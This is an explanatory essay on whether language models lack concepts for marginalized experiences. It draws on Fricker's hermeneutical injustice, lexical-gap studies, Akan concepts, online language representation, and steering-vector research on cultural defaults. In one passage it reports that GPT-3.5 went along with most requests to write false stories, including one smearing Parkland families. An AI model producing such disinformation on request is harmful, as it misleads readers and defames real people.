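# Do language models lack the concepts needed to represent marginalized experiences?

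## What it would mean for a language model to lack a concept

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text. Dominant groups wrote most of that text, and more of it is in English than in any other language. Researchers disagree about whether the models therefore lack some of the concepts that other people need to describe their lives, and part of the disagreement is over what "lacking a concept" means. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker developed the current form of the idea that a whole society can lack a concept and that people can suffer as a result. Others had noticed the problem before her (Betty Friedan wrote in 1963 of a "problem that has no name"), but Fricker's account has been by far the most influential. Its central example is the story of a woman named Carmita Wood.

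Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, tells the story in detail. Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand in his pocket. The stress gave her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get it, and quit in 1974. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left, and Wood could say only that her reasons were personal. The department turned down her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went for help to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group, where every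 woman had a similar story. They decided to hold a public meeting, and when they needed a name to advertise it under, somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) describes a pool of meanings that almost anyone in a society can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. These hermeneutical resources are the shared words, concepts and stories with which people make sense of experience and explain it to others. People who have little say in forming them are a marginalized group in the sense used here, whether they are a culture, a language community or a group within one society. They suffer hermeneutical injustice when their unjust exclusion leaves the shared resources unable to make their experience intelligible. The definition requires this exclusion because a gap that arose by accident would be bad luck, not an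 injustice. Fricker also describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credit than she deserves. Wood would have suffered this if the official had understood her but disbelieved her because she was a woman.

Fricker treats Wood's case as the extreme one, in which a person cannot make full sense of her experience even to herself. Clanchy notes that several critics doubt this because it is hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist group. Susan Brownmiller's memoir, on which Fricker relies, describes Wood as "ashamed and embarrassed" in front of the official (the University of Canberra's BroadAgenda reprints the passage), which is a different obstacle from lacking a concept. According to the University of Bristol's *Woman Alone*, the abstract of a talk on Wood's archive, she turned to the feminists at least partly for help in proving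 that she had left for good reason. The safer reading is that she knew a good deal about what had happened to her but had no phrase that the official would recognize.

Fricker's own theory allows for a concept that is missing from the common pool but in daily use somewhere else. Between the person who is confused and the person whom nearly everyone understands, she places communities with rich vocabularies that outsiders do not share. Within a couple of years of the first meetings, feminists were readily naming sexual harassment while employers still had no such concept. Anyone who says that a concept is "missing" therefore has to say from where, and with language models there are more places it could be missing from.

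### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on every connection. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. At each of an enormous number of training steps, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones so far, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a trained model might put the highest probability on "be".

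A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then revises the vector using other tokens in the text. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" comes to carry information about the class. The vector for a token at a given layer is the model's internal state at that point. Nobody writes definitions into the model. If it has anything like a concept of sexual harassment, that concept formed in its weights because it helped the model predict what people wrote about sexual harassment.

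After this first stage, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is poor at conversation. Post-training turns it into a chatbot. Developers train it on sample prompts paired with good answers, and then on human rankings of its own answers (some also use written principles), so that it favors responses people judge helpful, honest and harmless. After post-training, a model may be able to explain a concept but hardly ever use it in its ordinary answers.

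### What counts as having a concept

A workable test for whether a model has a concept is whether it recognizes instances of the concept, draws the right inferences from it, and uses it when it fits. Suppose we give a model Wood's story without the phrase "sexual harassment". A model with the concept would classify the professor's conduct correctly. It would infer that Wood had a good reason to leave, and that a friendly manner from the professor would not change this. If asked what she should write on the benefit form, it would supply the phrase, or a decent paraphrase, without a hint. A model can have some of these abilities without the others, and each comes in degrees.

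The test doesn't settle whether the model understands anything, and philosophers disagree about that. Skeptics such as Bender and Koller hold that a system trained on text alone never connects its words to the world, like someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language. One reply, among those Millière and Buckner survey, is that words refer to things through a chain of use running back to the things themselves, so a model trained on human writing may inherit the reference. This may well be right, but reference alone is not enough for the question here, because on the same theory a speaker can refer to something while being wrong about nearly all of it. A model that referred to sexual harassment but described it as clumsy courtship would not have helped Wood.

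Piantadosi and Hill argue instead that words like "justice", which have no clear object to refer to, get their meaning from their place in a web of related concepts, and that text is rich evidence of this web. This account suits most hermeneutical resources better, since they are more like "justice" than like "chair". It also has a weakness, because nobody has settled whether the statistical patterns in a model amount to the inferences that give a concept its meaning or only imitate them.

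Part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses that information. To test this for grammatical number, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read from the internal state whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then erase that information and check whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong, which it does. This still doesn't establish everything philosophers want from a representation, which must also be capable of being mistaken, and that requires some account of what the state has the function of tracking. Probes can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so the probes were evidently detecting something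 other than truth.

A model's behavior is no easier to interpret. The model may pass a test because it has memorized similar wording, or fail for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Four ways to lack a concept

An emotion word makes a convenient example, because it keeps the question of language apart from the question of injustice. Jung, Shin and Bergen (2026), in *EVOKE*, compiled emotion words in Korean and English and identified the ones without a counterpart in the other language. One of the Korean words is 기고만장하다 (*gigomanjanghada*), which has two senses. The first is "enraged". The other is something like being in one's glory: puffed up, and showing it, because everything is going one's way. English has a word for the rage and needs a phrase for the glory. To say that a model "lacks" this second idea could mean any of the following:

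1. English, the language it mostly learned from, has no single word for the idea.
2. The model's internal state does not distinguish the idea from its neighbors, such as plain pride.
3. The internal state does distinguish it, but the model does not produce it unasked.
4. The model produces a distorted version of it.

A language may have **no single word** for a concept, which linguists call a lexical gap. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) counts a concept as a lexical gap even if speakers can express it by combining words. Familiar examples are German *Schadenfreude* (joy at another's misfortune) and Japanese *komorebi* (sunlight filtering through trees). Under this definition, people can have a concept without a word for it. An English speaker who knows no Korean but hears a Korean word explained as "puffed up because everything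 is going his way" can pick out colleagues who fit the description and predict how a bad month will affect them. English also has no single word for sexual harassment. The women around Farley gave it a fixed two-word expression that other people could learn to recognize.

Vocabulary gaps also run in both directions. Korean has no one-word equivalent for "lovesick", but that doesn't mean Koreans never feel lovesick. Still, these gaps cause practical problems. Many languages have no direct equivalent for kinship terms like "brother", and Jung and colleagues cite work in which machine translation distorted sentences containing such terms more than other sentences, in all five target languages studied.

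A model could lack a concept because its internal state doesn't distinguish that concept from another. If the vector for *gigomanjanghada* in its second sense were interchangeable with the vector for "proud", nothing the model computed afterwards could depend on the difference. Jung and colleagues tested something close to this in models trained only on Korean and English text. They put emotion adjectives into the frame "I am ___" in each language and measured how close each word's vector was to its nearest neighbor in the other language. They repeated this in 4,000 variants for each source language. In 94 percent of the variants, Korean gap words tended to be further from any English word than ordinary Korean words were. A classifier built on these distances scored 0.81 for Korean, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. It identified 18 of the 19 Korean gap words, with some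 false alarms.

The models did not simply represent the Korean words as their closest English equivalents. This is some evidence that a model can represent a concept that has no English word, but it is weaker than it looks, because a word that a model has barely learned might also lie far from everything in English. Results from models trained on Korean are also limited evidence about models trained mainly on English. The one Korean word that the classifier missed was *gigomanjanghada*. Jung and colleagues attribute this to its two senses, which the sentence "I am ___" could not separate. If they are right, the fault was in the measurement, and a failed test does not always mean that the model lacks the concept.

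**Present but not produced.** A model might be able to define *gigomanjanghada* when asked and choose it correctly from a list, yet never express the idea by default, that is, when the prompt names no culture or group. If a user described a coworker who has had two good quarters and now lectures everyone in the office, the model would always answer "arrogant" or "confident". The Korean word would be out of place in a conversation with an English speaker, and a good paraphrase would do just as well, so the model fails only if the idea never comes up in any form. This failure matters little for an emotion word but a great deal for somebody in Wood's position, because a person who has never heard of a concept cannot ask for it by name.

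The model might produce the concept in a distorted form. It might offer *gigomanjanghada* readily but explain it as "arrogant", leaving out the run of success that brings the feeling on, or blend it with the other sense and describe an angry man. This kind of failure is hard to notice because nothing would appear to be missing. Falbo (2022) makes a parallel point about people in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, arguing that Fricker's emphasis on gaps is too narrow because distorting and oppressive concepts can crowd out an accurate one that is already available.

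These failures can look alike from the outside. *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) compared how models respond to people's feelings in Korean and in English, and concluded that current models have "cultural blind spots". Models trained mainly on English struggled to respond appropriately to situations involving Korean emotion words with no English equivalent. But a model would be expected to reply poorly whether it lacked the concept, had it but left it out, or had a distorted version of it. Distinguishing these cases requires both asking the model directly about the concept and examining its internal state.

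### Three views

Most writers on language models and marginalized experiences hold one of three views. The first is that models lack the concepts, because a model trained largely on text by dominant groups never learns the distinctions that other people draw. The second is that models have the concepts but don't use them unless a prompt calls for them. The third is that models have the concepts, but in a form distorted toward the outlook of the people who wrote most of the text.

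All three could easily be true of the same model, each for different concepts. Which one is true of a given concept matters for pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems serve people with differing values and outlooks. Asking a model to answer from another group's standpoint can bring out a concept it has, but a model that never formed the concept can only guess.

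## The view that models lack the concepts

Most people who hold that language models lack the concepts of marginalized groups are philosophers and ethicists. They argue mainly from how models learn, and few have tested a model. Lockwood (2026), for example, writes in *Equity Bias* that hermeneutical injustice arises in AI when systems "lack the conceptual resources to interpret marginalised experiences", because a model trained on the data of a dominant culture inherits that culture's blind spots. One of her examples is a set of diagnostic tools, trained mostly on male cases, that misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men. That is a serious failure, but it could be plain inaccuracy, since a system can do worse for some people than for others without lacking any concept.

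Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, work the idea out in more detail. They start from Fricker's testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, ask what each becomes when a machine generates text and images, and arrive at four kinds:

- *Amplified testimonial injustice*: a model repeats and magnifies prejudice from its training data. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave GPT-3.5 100 prompts asking for false stories, and it went along with 80 of them. One of the resulting texts claimed that the grieving families of the Parkland school shooting were hired actors.
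- *Manipulative testimonial injustice*: people deliberately use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group. Users of the forum 4chan passed around a guide to making white supremacist memes with Microsoft's image generator.
- *Generative hermeneutical ignorance*: a model lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand human experiences, and so erases or misportrays them.
- *Hermeneutical access injustice*: a model gives some groups worse access to information than others. Asked about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, GPT-3.5 gave lower death counts on average in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish.

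Only generative hermeneutical ignorance is about missing concepts. Fricker's hermeneutical injustice involves a gap between people, as when Carmita Wood had no phrase that she and a New York official could both use. In generative hermeneutical ignorance, the gap is in the model, and the people concerned may have a good concept that they use every day. Kay and colleagues also distinguish it from "willful" hermeneutical ignorance, the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's term for continuing to misunderstand an experience after the people who have it have explained it. Developers can be guilty of that if they dismiss complaints about their systems.

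Kay and colleagues give two explanations for why a model would have such gaps, without quite separating them. One is that culturally dominant voices fill the web and dominant groups decide what a good answer looks like. The other is that models "lack embodied knowledge and cultural history", which people pick up by living. Better data could fix the first problem but wouldn't give models lived experience. Kay and colleagues call the limitations "inherent" to current technology, yet they recommend collecting more accounts from underrepresented groups, with their consent, and even using models to help people articulate experiences that are hard to put into words. They also want developers to preserve diverse voices that fine-tuning would otherwise suppress, which assumes that the model already contains those voices. Their main example, a set of generated photographs in which groups from throughout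 history grin like modern Americans, looks more like a distorted representation than a missing one.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, restates generative hermeneutical ignorance without the ambiguity, attributing it to missing training data. On his reading, a system cannot output a group's ways of making sense of things because they are not in its "information space" and cannot be reproduced from it. This is the plainest form of the view, and it has the merit of being falsifiable.

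### Concepts that do not pass through English

A system can lack a concept because of how it was designed, as well as because of missing text. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) borrows the term "language modeling bias" from Helm and colleagues to describe a preference for certain languages that designers build into the technology, usually unintentionally. A system with this bias represents the languages of powerful groups precisely but is much less able to represent ideas that matter to others. Speakers of other languages then have to simplify what they want to express to fit what the system can represent.

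Kinship terms give the clearest examples. Everyday Hungarian has a word for an elder brother but only a rare one for a brother of any age. In 2022, a mainstream machine translator rendered "My brother is three years younger than me" as Hungarian for "My elder brother is three years younger than me", probably because it used the more frequent word. It made the same error in Japanese, Korean and Mongolian. French and Italian both mark whether a cousin is male or female, but translating between them through English loses the distinction, so a female cousin who married a man in the French sentence can become a male cousin in the Italian. These errors come from older translation software, and they don't prove that it lacked the concept of an elder brother, since it may have had the concept and failed to use it.

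Multilingual dictionaries for computers are better evidence for this view. Some of them connect the words of hundreds of languages by attaching each word to one of roughly 100,000 meanings, all drawn from an English database called WordNet. Swahili and Japanese have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, while English uses "rice" for both. When the Swahili and Japanese words all attach to the English meaning, the Swahili word for uncooked rice can't be reliably matched to its Japanese equivalent. More Swahili text would not fix this, because the dictionary is designed without a separate meaning for uncooked rice.

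A large language model has no such fixed list of meanings, and the Korean emotion words discussed above got their own positions in models trained on Korean and English. So the dictionaries show that a design can exclude a concept, but not that the design of language models does.

People can also easily mistake a missing word for a missing concept. Khanna and Li imagine a model whose isiZulu training text contains no terms for dinosaurs or evolution, and conclude that it could do little for scientific discussion in isiZulu. They are probably right, but the model would have learned a great deal about dinosaurs from English and would lack only a way to talk about them to isiZulu speakers. The hard cases are concepts that the model could not have learned from any language in its training text.

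### Erasing the differences between cultures

Mollema adds a further kind of injustice to the four, which he calls generative hermeneutical erasure. He defines it as the suppression by language models of differences in how cultures know and conceptualize the world. The idea rests on an image from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared our firmest certainties to the hinges on which a door turns. Some concepts have to stand fast for us before we can ask or doubt anything else. Once "sexual harassment" stood fast as the name of a serious wrong, a woman could know that it had happened to her and accuse someone with conviction. Mollema worries that models repeat whatever is statistically common and push what is rare to the margins, so that people who rely on them gradually lose hinges of their own. (Whether people really do lose concepts this way is a separate question from what the models contain.)

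Mollema considers the objection that dominant and marginalized groups share much of their everyday knowledge. For example, everybody who drives knows what to do when the fuel gauge points to "E". He agrees, but replies that models reproduce this shared knowledge well and suppress the knowledge that a culture does not share with the West.

Mollema's main example comes from the Akan, a people of Ghana and Ivory Coast. In Akan thought, a person is explained partly through four concepts: *okra*, which gives life to the body; *sunsum*, an activating principle; *mogya*, blood as the social nature of a human being; and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" None of the answers mentioned any of the four concepts.

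But Mollema concedes that models can define these words. His objection is that they don't use them to explain anything unless asked, which is at least partway to the view that models have the concepts but don't use them. His four questions named no culture, so they could not distinguish a model without the Akan concepts from one that had them and answered along more familiar lines. Another of his examples is the Chinese model DeepSeek's refusal to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is, but a refusal is not evidence of what a model has learned.

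It is also unclear what ChatGPT should have answered. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that absence alone does not amount to erasure. For example, a summary doesn't erase a person's nationality if the original article never gave it. They define erasure as giving something less emphasis than a better alternative would, where "better" means doing less to reproduce some unjust pattern. Anyone who alleges erasure therefore has to describe the alternative. They find that Mollema describes the background injustice well (the colonial imposition of one culture's concepts on another) but leaves the alternative unclear. Mollema says that ChatGPT need not answer along Akan lines by default. Perhaps it should mention that cultures differ on what gives life to the body, or mention this only to users in Ghana. Until somebody settles what the right answer is,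 we can't count how often models get it wrong.

Their definition of erasure can still cover a model that fails because its training data lacked the relevant knowledge. Users may reasonably expect a general-purpose system to draw on knowledge written in many languages, even if its developers trained it only on English. If it then answers badly about a non-Western tradition, Liu and colleagues would allow that this might be erasure.

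### Who gets to write the text

The view also depends on a claim about training data, which is better supported. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) reports that Bengali and English have comparable numbers of native speakers, but Bengali has thousands of times fewer language resources. Khanna and Li contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply training text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence there.

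They then make the comparison for all 7,613 languages in the catalogue *Ethnologue*. Each language gets a score for vitality, which combines its number of first-language speakers with a standard rating of how securely parents pass it on to children. It gets another for what they call digitality, its presence in 159 billion web pages, 64 million Wikipedia articles and several collections of datasets, models and recordings. Subtracting vitality from digitality shows how over- or underrepresented the language is online. Khanna and Li sort the results into four groups:

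| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | high | high | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | low | high | 6% |
| Fading Voices | low | low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | high | low | 27% |

Khanna and Li's argument centers on the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants, languages with little digital presence for their number of speakers. These languages cluster in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, and Khanna and Li attribute this to colonial rule and to institutions' later decisions about which languages deserved keyboards, spell-checkers and funding. Because the gap has these causes, they call it epistemic injustice, which by Fricker's definition cannot be accidental.

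The name "Invisible Giants" exaggerates the size of some of these languages. Khanna and Li repeatedly describe them as having millions of speakers, but only a few hundred languages have a million speakers each, so this must be true of the group as a whole, as they put it at one point. Their cutoffs are also puzzling, because they say they split the languages at the median, which would normally put half on each side, but 60 percent land on the high side for vitality and only 39 percent for digitality. The web data are from November 2023. None of this undermines the broad finding that many healthy languages are scarce online.

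They infer too much from this, writing that models "cannot represent" the knowledge and lived experiences of the communities that speak these languages if training data exclude them. They did not test any model, and they overlook that people also write about a community in languages other than its own. For example, English Wikipedia has an article on *ntoro*, one of Mollema's Akan terms. Many speakers of small languages also write in larger ones. The information that reaches models this way may be sparse or come from outsiders, but some does reach them.

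### The argument step by step

Put together, these writers share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Dominant groups wrote most of the text that models learn from, and they wrote it in a small number of languages. (Empirical.)
2. Some marginalized groups have concepts that rarely or never occur in this text. (Empirical.)
3. A model forms a concept only if the training text contains enough examples of people using it. (Empirical.)
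4. So models do not form these concepts. (Follows from 2 and 3.)
5. A model without a concept cannot recognize, explain or bring up the experiences that depend on it, however people prompt it. (Mostly a matter of what "having a concept" means.)
6. So models cannot put those experiences into words. (Follows from 4 and 5.)
7. Where unjust exclusion kept the concepts out of the text, this inability is a hermeneutical injustice. (Moral, but it depends on the history.)

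Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. It supports premise 2 but does not establish it, because a shortage of text in a language does not imply a shortage of text about its speakers' ideas. To establish premise 2, someone would have to look for particular concepts.

The argument seems to me to depend on how much text counts as "enough" in premise 3. There is some evidence that language software represents words poorly when they are rare in its training text. Liu and colleagues describe work by Dev and colleagues from 2021 on the vectors that such software assigned to English pronouns. The nearest neighbors of "he" and "she" were sensible, but those of "xe", a pronoun that some nonbinary people use, were acronyms, and those of "ze" were Polish words. The software had evidently learned next to nothing about "xe" or "ze". Still, these systems were much simpler than today's chatbots, and a system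 that has learned nothing about "xe" might have learned about nonbinary people from sentences that use other words.

A model might also be able to assemble a missing concept from parts, much as the women around Lin Farley did when they combined "sexual" and "harassment", which were already ordinary English words. Premise 5 needs an exception for prompts that explain the concept. A user who describes *sunsum* at length and then asks the model to apply it has supplied a small amount of the text that was missing from training.

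### Whether a concept requires the experience

In a stronger version of the view, models lack the concepts because they lack "embodied knowledge". A language model has never had a body, a childhood or a boss. If this is right, a system that only reads could never acquire the concept of sexual harassment, however many women's accounts it read.

Taken literally, this argument implies that models lack everyone's concepts, since a model has never been a contented American suburbanite or an Akan elder. It therefore gives no reason to single out marginalized groups. It also implies that a man who has never been sexually harassed cannot have the concept of sexual harassment, in which case Farley's group would have had little reason to hold a public meeting.

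A more careful answer draws on work about people. *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice* (Fürst, 2023) distinguishes phenomenal concepts from public ones. A phenomenal concept picks out an experience by what it is like to have it. Having the experience and paying attention to it is both necessary and sufficient for acquiring the concept. Public concepts can be shared, and people can acquire them without having the experience. For example, someone who has never given birth can learn the concept of postpartum depression.

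Fürst uses Wood's story to show how people get from a phenomenal concept to one they can communicate. Each woman in Farley's group began with a phenomenal concept of her own experience, which she could not communicate directly. But she could compare the experience with feelings that did have names, such as intimidation, and describe what the man had done to cause it. As they talked, the women came to think of it as the experience that such behavior typically causes in people like them. They could then judge whether a name fit, and they rejected "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" before settling on "sexual harassment".

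The concept that Wood had needed at the benefits office was the public one. Her own experience told her what the professor's conduct felt like, but according to Fürst only the public concept captures its causes, the position of the victims and why it is wrong. Since people can learn public concepts without the experience, the fact that a model hasn't had the experience is no reason to think it can't learn them too. (This assumes that text can teach a model concepts at all, which skeptics like Bender and Koller would deny for every concept alike.)

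The reply leaves a fair amount of the lived-experience argument unanswered. Fürst uses the philosopher Yuri Cath's ranking of ways to know what an experience is like. Gold-standard knowledge comes from having had the experience, silver from having had a similar one, perhaps with the help of imagination, and bronze from description alone. A man who has never been harassed but has felt threatened can reach silver, and Fürst thinks this should be enough for him to see that harassment is harmful and that he ought to help prevent it. If a language model has no experiences, it can't get past bronze. Fürst also suggests in a note that fully understanding such an experience probably takes both the public and the phenomenal concept. So a model could define sexual harassment correctly, classify cases and draw the right inferences, and still understand less than Wood did.

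Experience also matters for making new concepts. The women could reject "sexual coercion" because they knew the experience the phrase had to describe. A model can generate hundreds of candidates, but it can check them only against what people have already managed to write, not against experience of its own. So although generative AI could help add to our hermeneutical resources, as Kay and colleagues propose, people who have had the experience would need to choose among the candidates.

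Fürst calls a concept public if outsiders could learn it, even when only a small group uses it so far. A concept that circulates only in conversation, in a language that few people write, is public but still out of a model's reach. The reply therefore removes the objection in principle, but whether models have these concepts still depends on their training data.

### What the view predicts

If a model lacks these concepts because its training data lacks the relevant text, it should fail even when the prompt names the culture. Suppose a user asks, "How would an Akan elder explain what gives life to the body?" A model that has the concept but doesn't normally use it should mention *okra*, while one that lacks it should answer with generalities about ancestors and spirits, or make something up. Mollema concedes that models can define the Akan terms, which suggests that the prediction fails for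 these four, though reciting a definition is a weak test. A stronger test would be to describe an unfamiliar family quarrel and ask what an Akan elder would say about each person's *sunsum*.

The view also predicts that only new data will bring much improvement. Asking the model to take another perspective, retraining it to prefer more diverse answers, or building a larger model from the same text should do little. Adding text in which people use the concept should help, although on the strong version even that would fail, which is another way to tell the two versions apart. The failures should be worst for the concepts that people have written least about in any language, not simply for those whose home language is scarce online.

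The new text would be slow to arrive for some languages. Khanna and Li say that Invisible Giants may still need tools such as standard spelling, keyboards and spell-checkers before their speakers can write at the scale that training requires. They also expect a vicious circle, in which a model's poor results discourage people from using their language online, which leaves the next model with even less to learn from.

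## The view that models have the concepts but do not use them by default

When a user asks GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answers "orange". When the user asks about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", which is the color of most pumpkins there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce their paper, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. The model has the local fact but doesn't use it unless the prompt names the place, a problem that more training text would not obviously solve.

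On the second view, many apparent gaps in a model's concepts are cases where the model has the concept but does not use it by default. ChatGPT's failure to mention *okra* in answer to Mollema's questions may be one of them.

### The explicit-implicit localization gap

Veselovsky and colleagues call a prompt explicit if it states where the user lives, and implicit if its language is the only clue. The explicit-implicit localization gap is the difference between the two in how likely the model is to give the answer that fits the place. For Turkey, it is

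P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + question, in English) − P(local answer | same question, in Turkish)

They measured the gap in seven models and five languages (English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali), with about 12,000 two-option questions from four datasets. The questions in one dataset are about which of two names is more likely to be the user's, such as Sergey or Bill. Those in another are about which of two cities is more likely to be the user's, such as Chicago or Istanbul. The third, which an OpenAI model wrote, has questions like "Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink?", with rakı and whiskey as the options. The last is CulturalBench, an existing test of customs, with the country names removed.

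The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya 8B, which was designed to be multilingual. Within the same model family, the gap was smaller in larger models. It fell from 35 points to 22 between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and from 37 to 20 between the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

The formula changes both the language and the mention of a country, so poor Bengali could explain part of the gap. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) argues that weak skill in a language often hides a model's cultural knowledge. But Veselovsky and colleagues also put a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", in front of the local-language question, and the gap shrank dramatically in every model. The language was the same as before, so language skill can't explain the whole gap.

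Some of the questions are also odd. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions when it had no context, which is reasonable because it could not have known where the person asking lived.

### Swapping internal states and steering

To find where in the model the choice of culture happens, Veselovsky and colleagues copied internal states from one prompt into another, a method called activation patching. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has 42 layers, and proceeded roughly like this:

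1. Give the model an English prompt such as "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey", to which it answers 1.
2. Give it a Russian translation with the options lettered A and B, and save the internal state of the last token after some layer.
3. Run the English prompt again, but overwrite the last token's state at that layer with the saved one.
4. See what the model answers, and repeat for the other layers.

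Swapping in the saved state at an early layer changes little, because the later layers draw on the English prompt again and undo the swap. After a swap at a late layer, the model answers with a letter, so the saved state already contained the finished output. After a swap between about layer 23 and layer 30, the model becomes more likely to answer 2, the number of the Russian name in the English prompt. The state at those layers seems to carry the choice of culture but not yet the form of the answer. When the saved state comes from a prompt that names the country, the same layers matter and the effect is stronger.

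The next step was to change the default directly. A steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (average state over prompts with "I live in Turkey") − (average state over the same prompts without it)

Averaging cancels out what is specific to each question and leaves what the mention of Turkey adds. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add this average, v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the internal state at one layer. Subtracting v instead pushes the answers toward the United States.

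Vectors computed from English prompts also worked on prompts in the other languages. A vector computed only from the questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 67 percent. On CulturalBench, the dataset closest to real customs, it raised the share only from 75 to 77 percent.

Veselovsky and colleagues also built a "universal" vector for each culture by averaging the vectors of all the *other* cultures. With two options, such a vector might do no more than rule out the American answer, so they repeated the test with five options, one from each culture. The figures are the percentage of answers that fit the country:

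| Country | Language only | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42 | 54 | 72 | 86 |
| France | 23 | 29 | 31 | 86 |
| Russia | 29 | 57 | 54 | 91 |
| Turkey | 29 | 44 | 53 | 84 |
| United States | 22 | 37 | 60 | 85 |

The universal vector helped everywhere. This suggests that the model has something like a general switch for answering as a local would, and that the language of the prompt then determines which country's locals it answers as. The vector might instead suppress American answers, leaving the language to determine which of the other four the model gives. That would also fit most of the table. The bottom row is puzzling under either explanation. When no country was named, the English prompts got the American answer only 22 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, which is hard to reconcile with a strong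 American default on these questions.

In multiple-choice tests, steering may also push a model toward an answer's label or position instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, computed a vector to push a model's judgments of behavior from "taboo" toward "expected", with C as the letter for "expected". When they reassigned the letters, the vector mostly kept pushing toward C. When they relabeled the options, it pushed toward Z and 3. On another dataset of moral judgments, however, the vectors followed the meaning. The layer-swapping result may have the same weakness, because the options in the published example come in the same order in both prompts, so the copied state could carry "the second one" instead of "the Russian one". The steering results are less vulnerable because Veselovsky and colleagues removed the option numbers and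 had the model write out its answer, and they also steered stories.

### What naming the culture costs

The stories came from 24 prompts, such as one for a short story about a boy and his kite, with 30 stories per prompt in each condition. When the prompt named the country, the stories' average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in the smaller Gemma and from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. GPT-4o also judged these stories to be more stereotyped.

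Steered stories were nearly as varied as those with no country named. GPT-4o judged them less stereotyped than stories from explicit prompts in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. However, most of these differences are small relative to their margins of error, and nobody from the cultures concerned read the stories.

Steering also sometimes produced answers from the wrong country's culture. With the Turkish vector, a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which the response attributed to Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These vectors therefore activate something less specific than Turkish or Bangladeshi culture.

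### Questions that leave out the place

People usually leave out what seems obvious to them, including where they live. *Location Not Found* (2026) introduces LocQA, a test built from 44 questions whose answers depend on a location they don't name, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues translated the questions into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places, which makes 2,156 items. They then counted how often 32 models gave the American answer to a question in another language, and subtracted how often that answer would also be correct locally by coincidence. The models gave the American answer in 50 percent of responses, while coincidence would account for 26 percent. The difference ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

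In 6.5 percent of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American one. More often (17.5 percent), the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one, as when a Korean speaker asked for "my" international dialing code and got Korea's, America's and Japan's. Responses that gave both answers support the second view, since they include the local fact. They are also reasonable replies to a vague question, because some Korean speakers live in the United States. The 24-point excess therefore overstates the harm.

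LocQA also offers evidence that post-training strengthens the default. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found more American bias afterwards in every model family. They attribute the increase to models listing several answers to be helpful, with the United States usually added as an extra. Both models in each pair had the same original training text, so that text can't be the only cause of the bias.

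Naming the place did not completely remove the bias. Among models that got more than 70 percent of answers right when told the place, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes.

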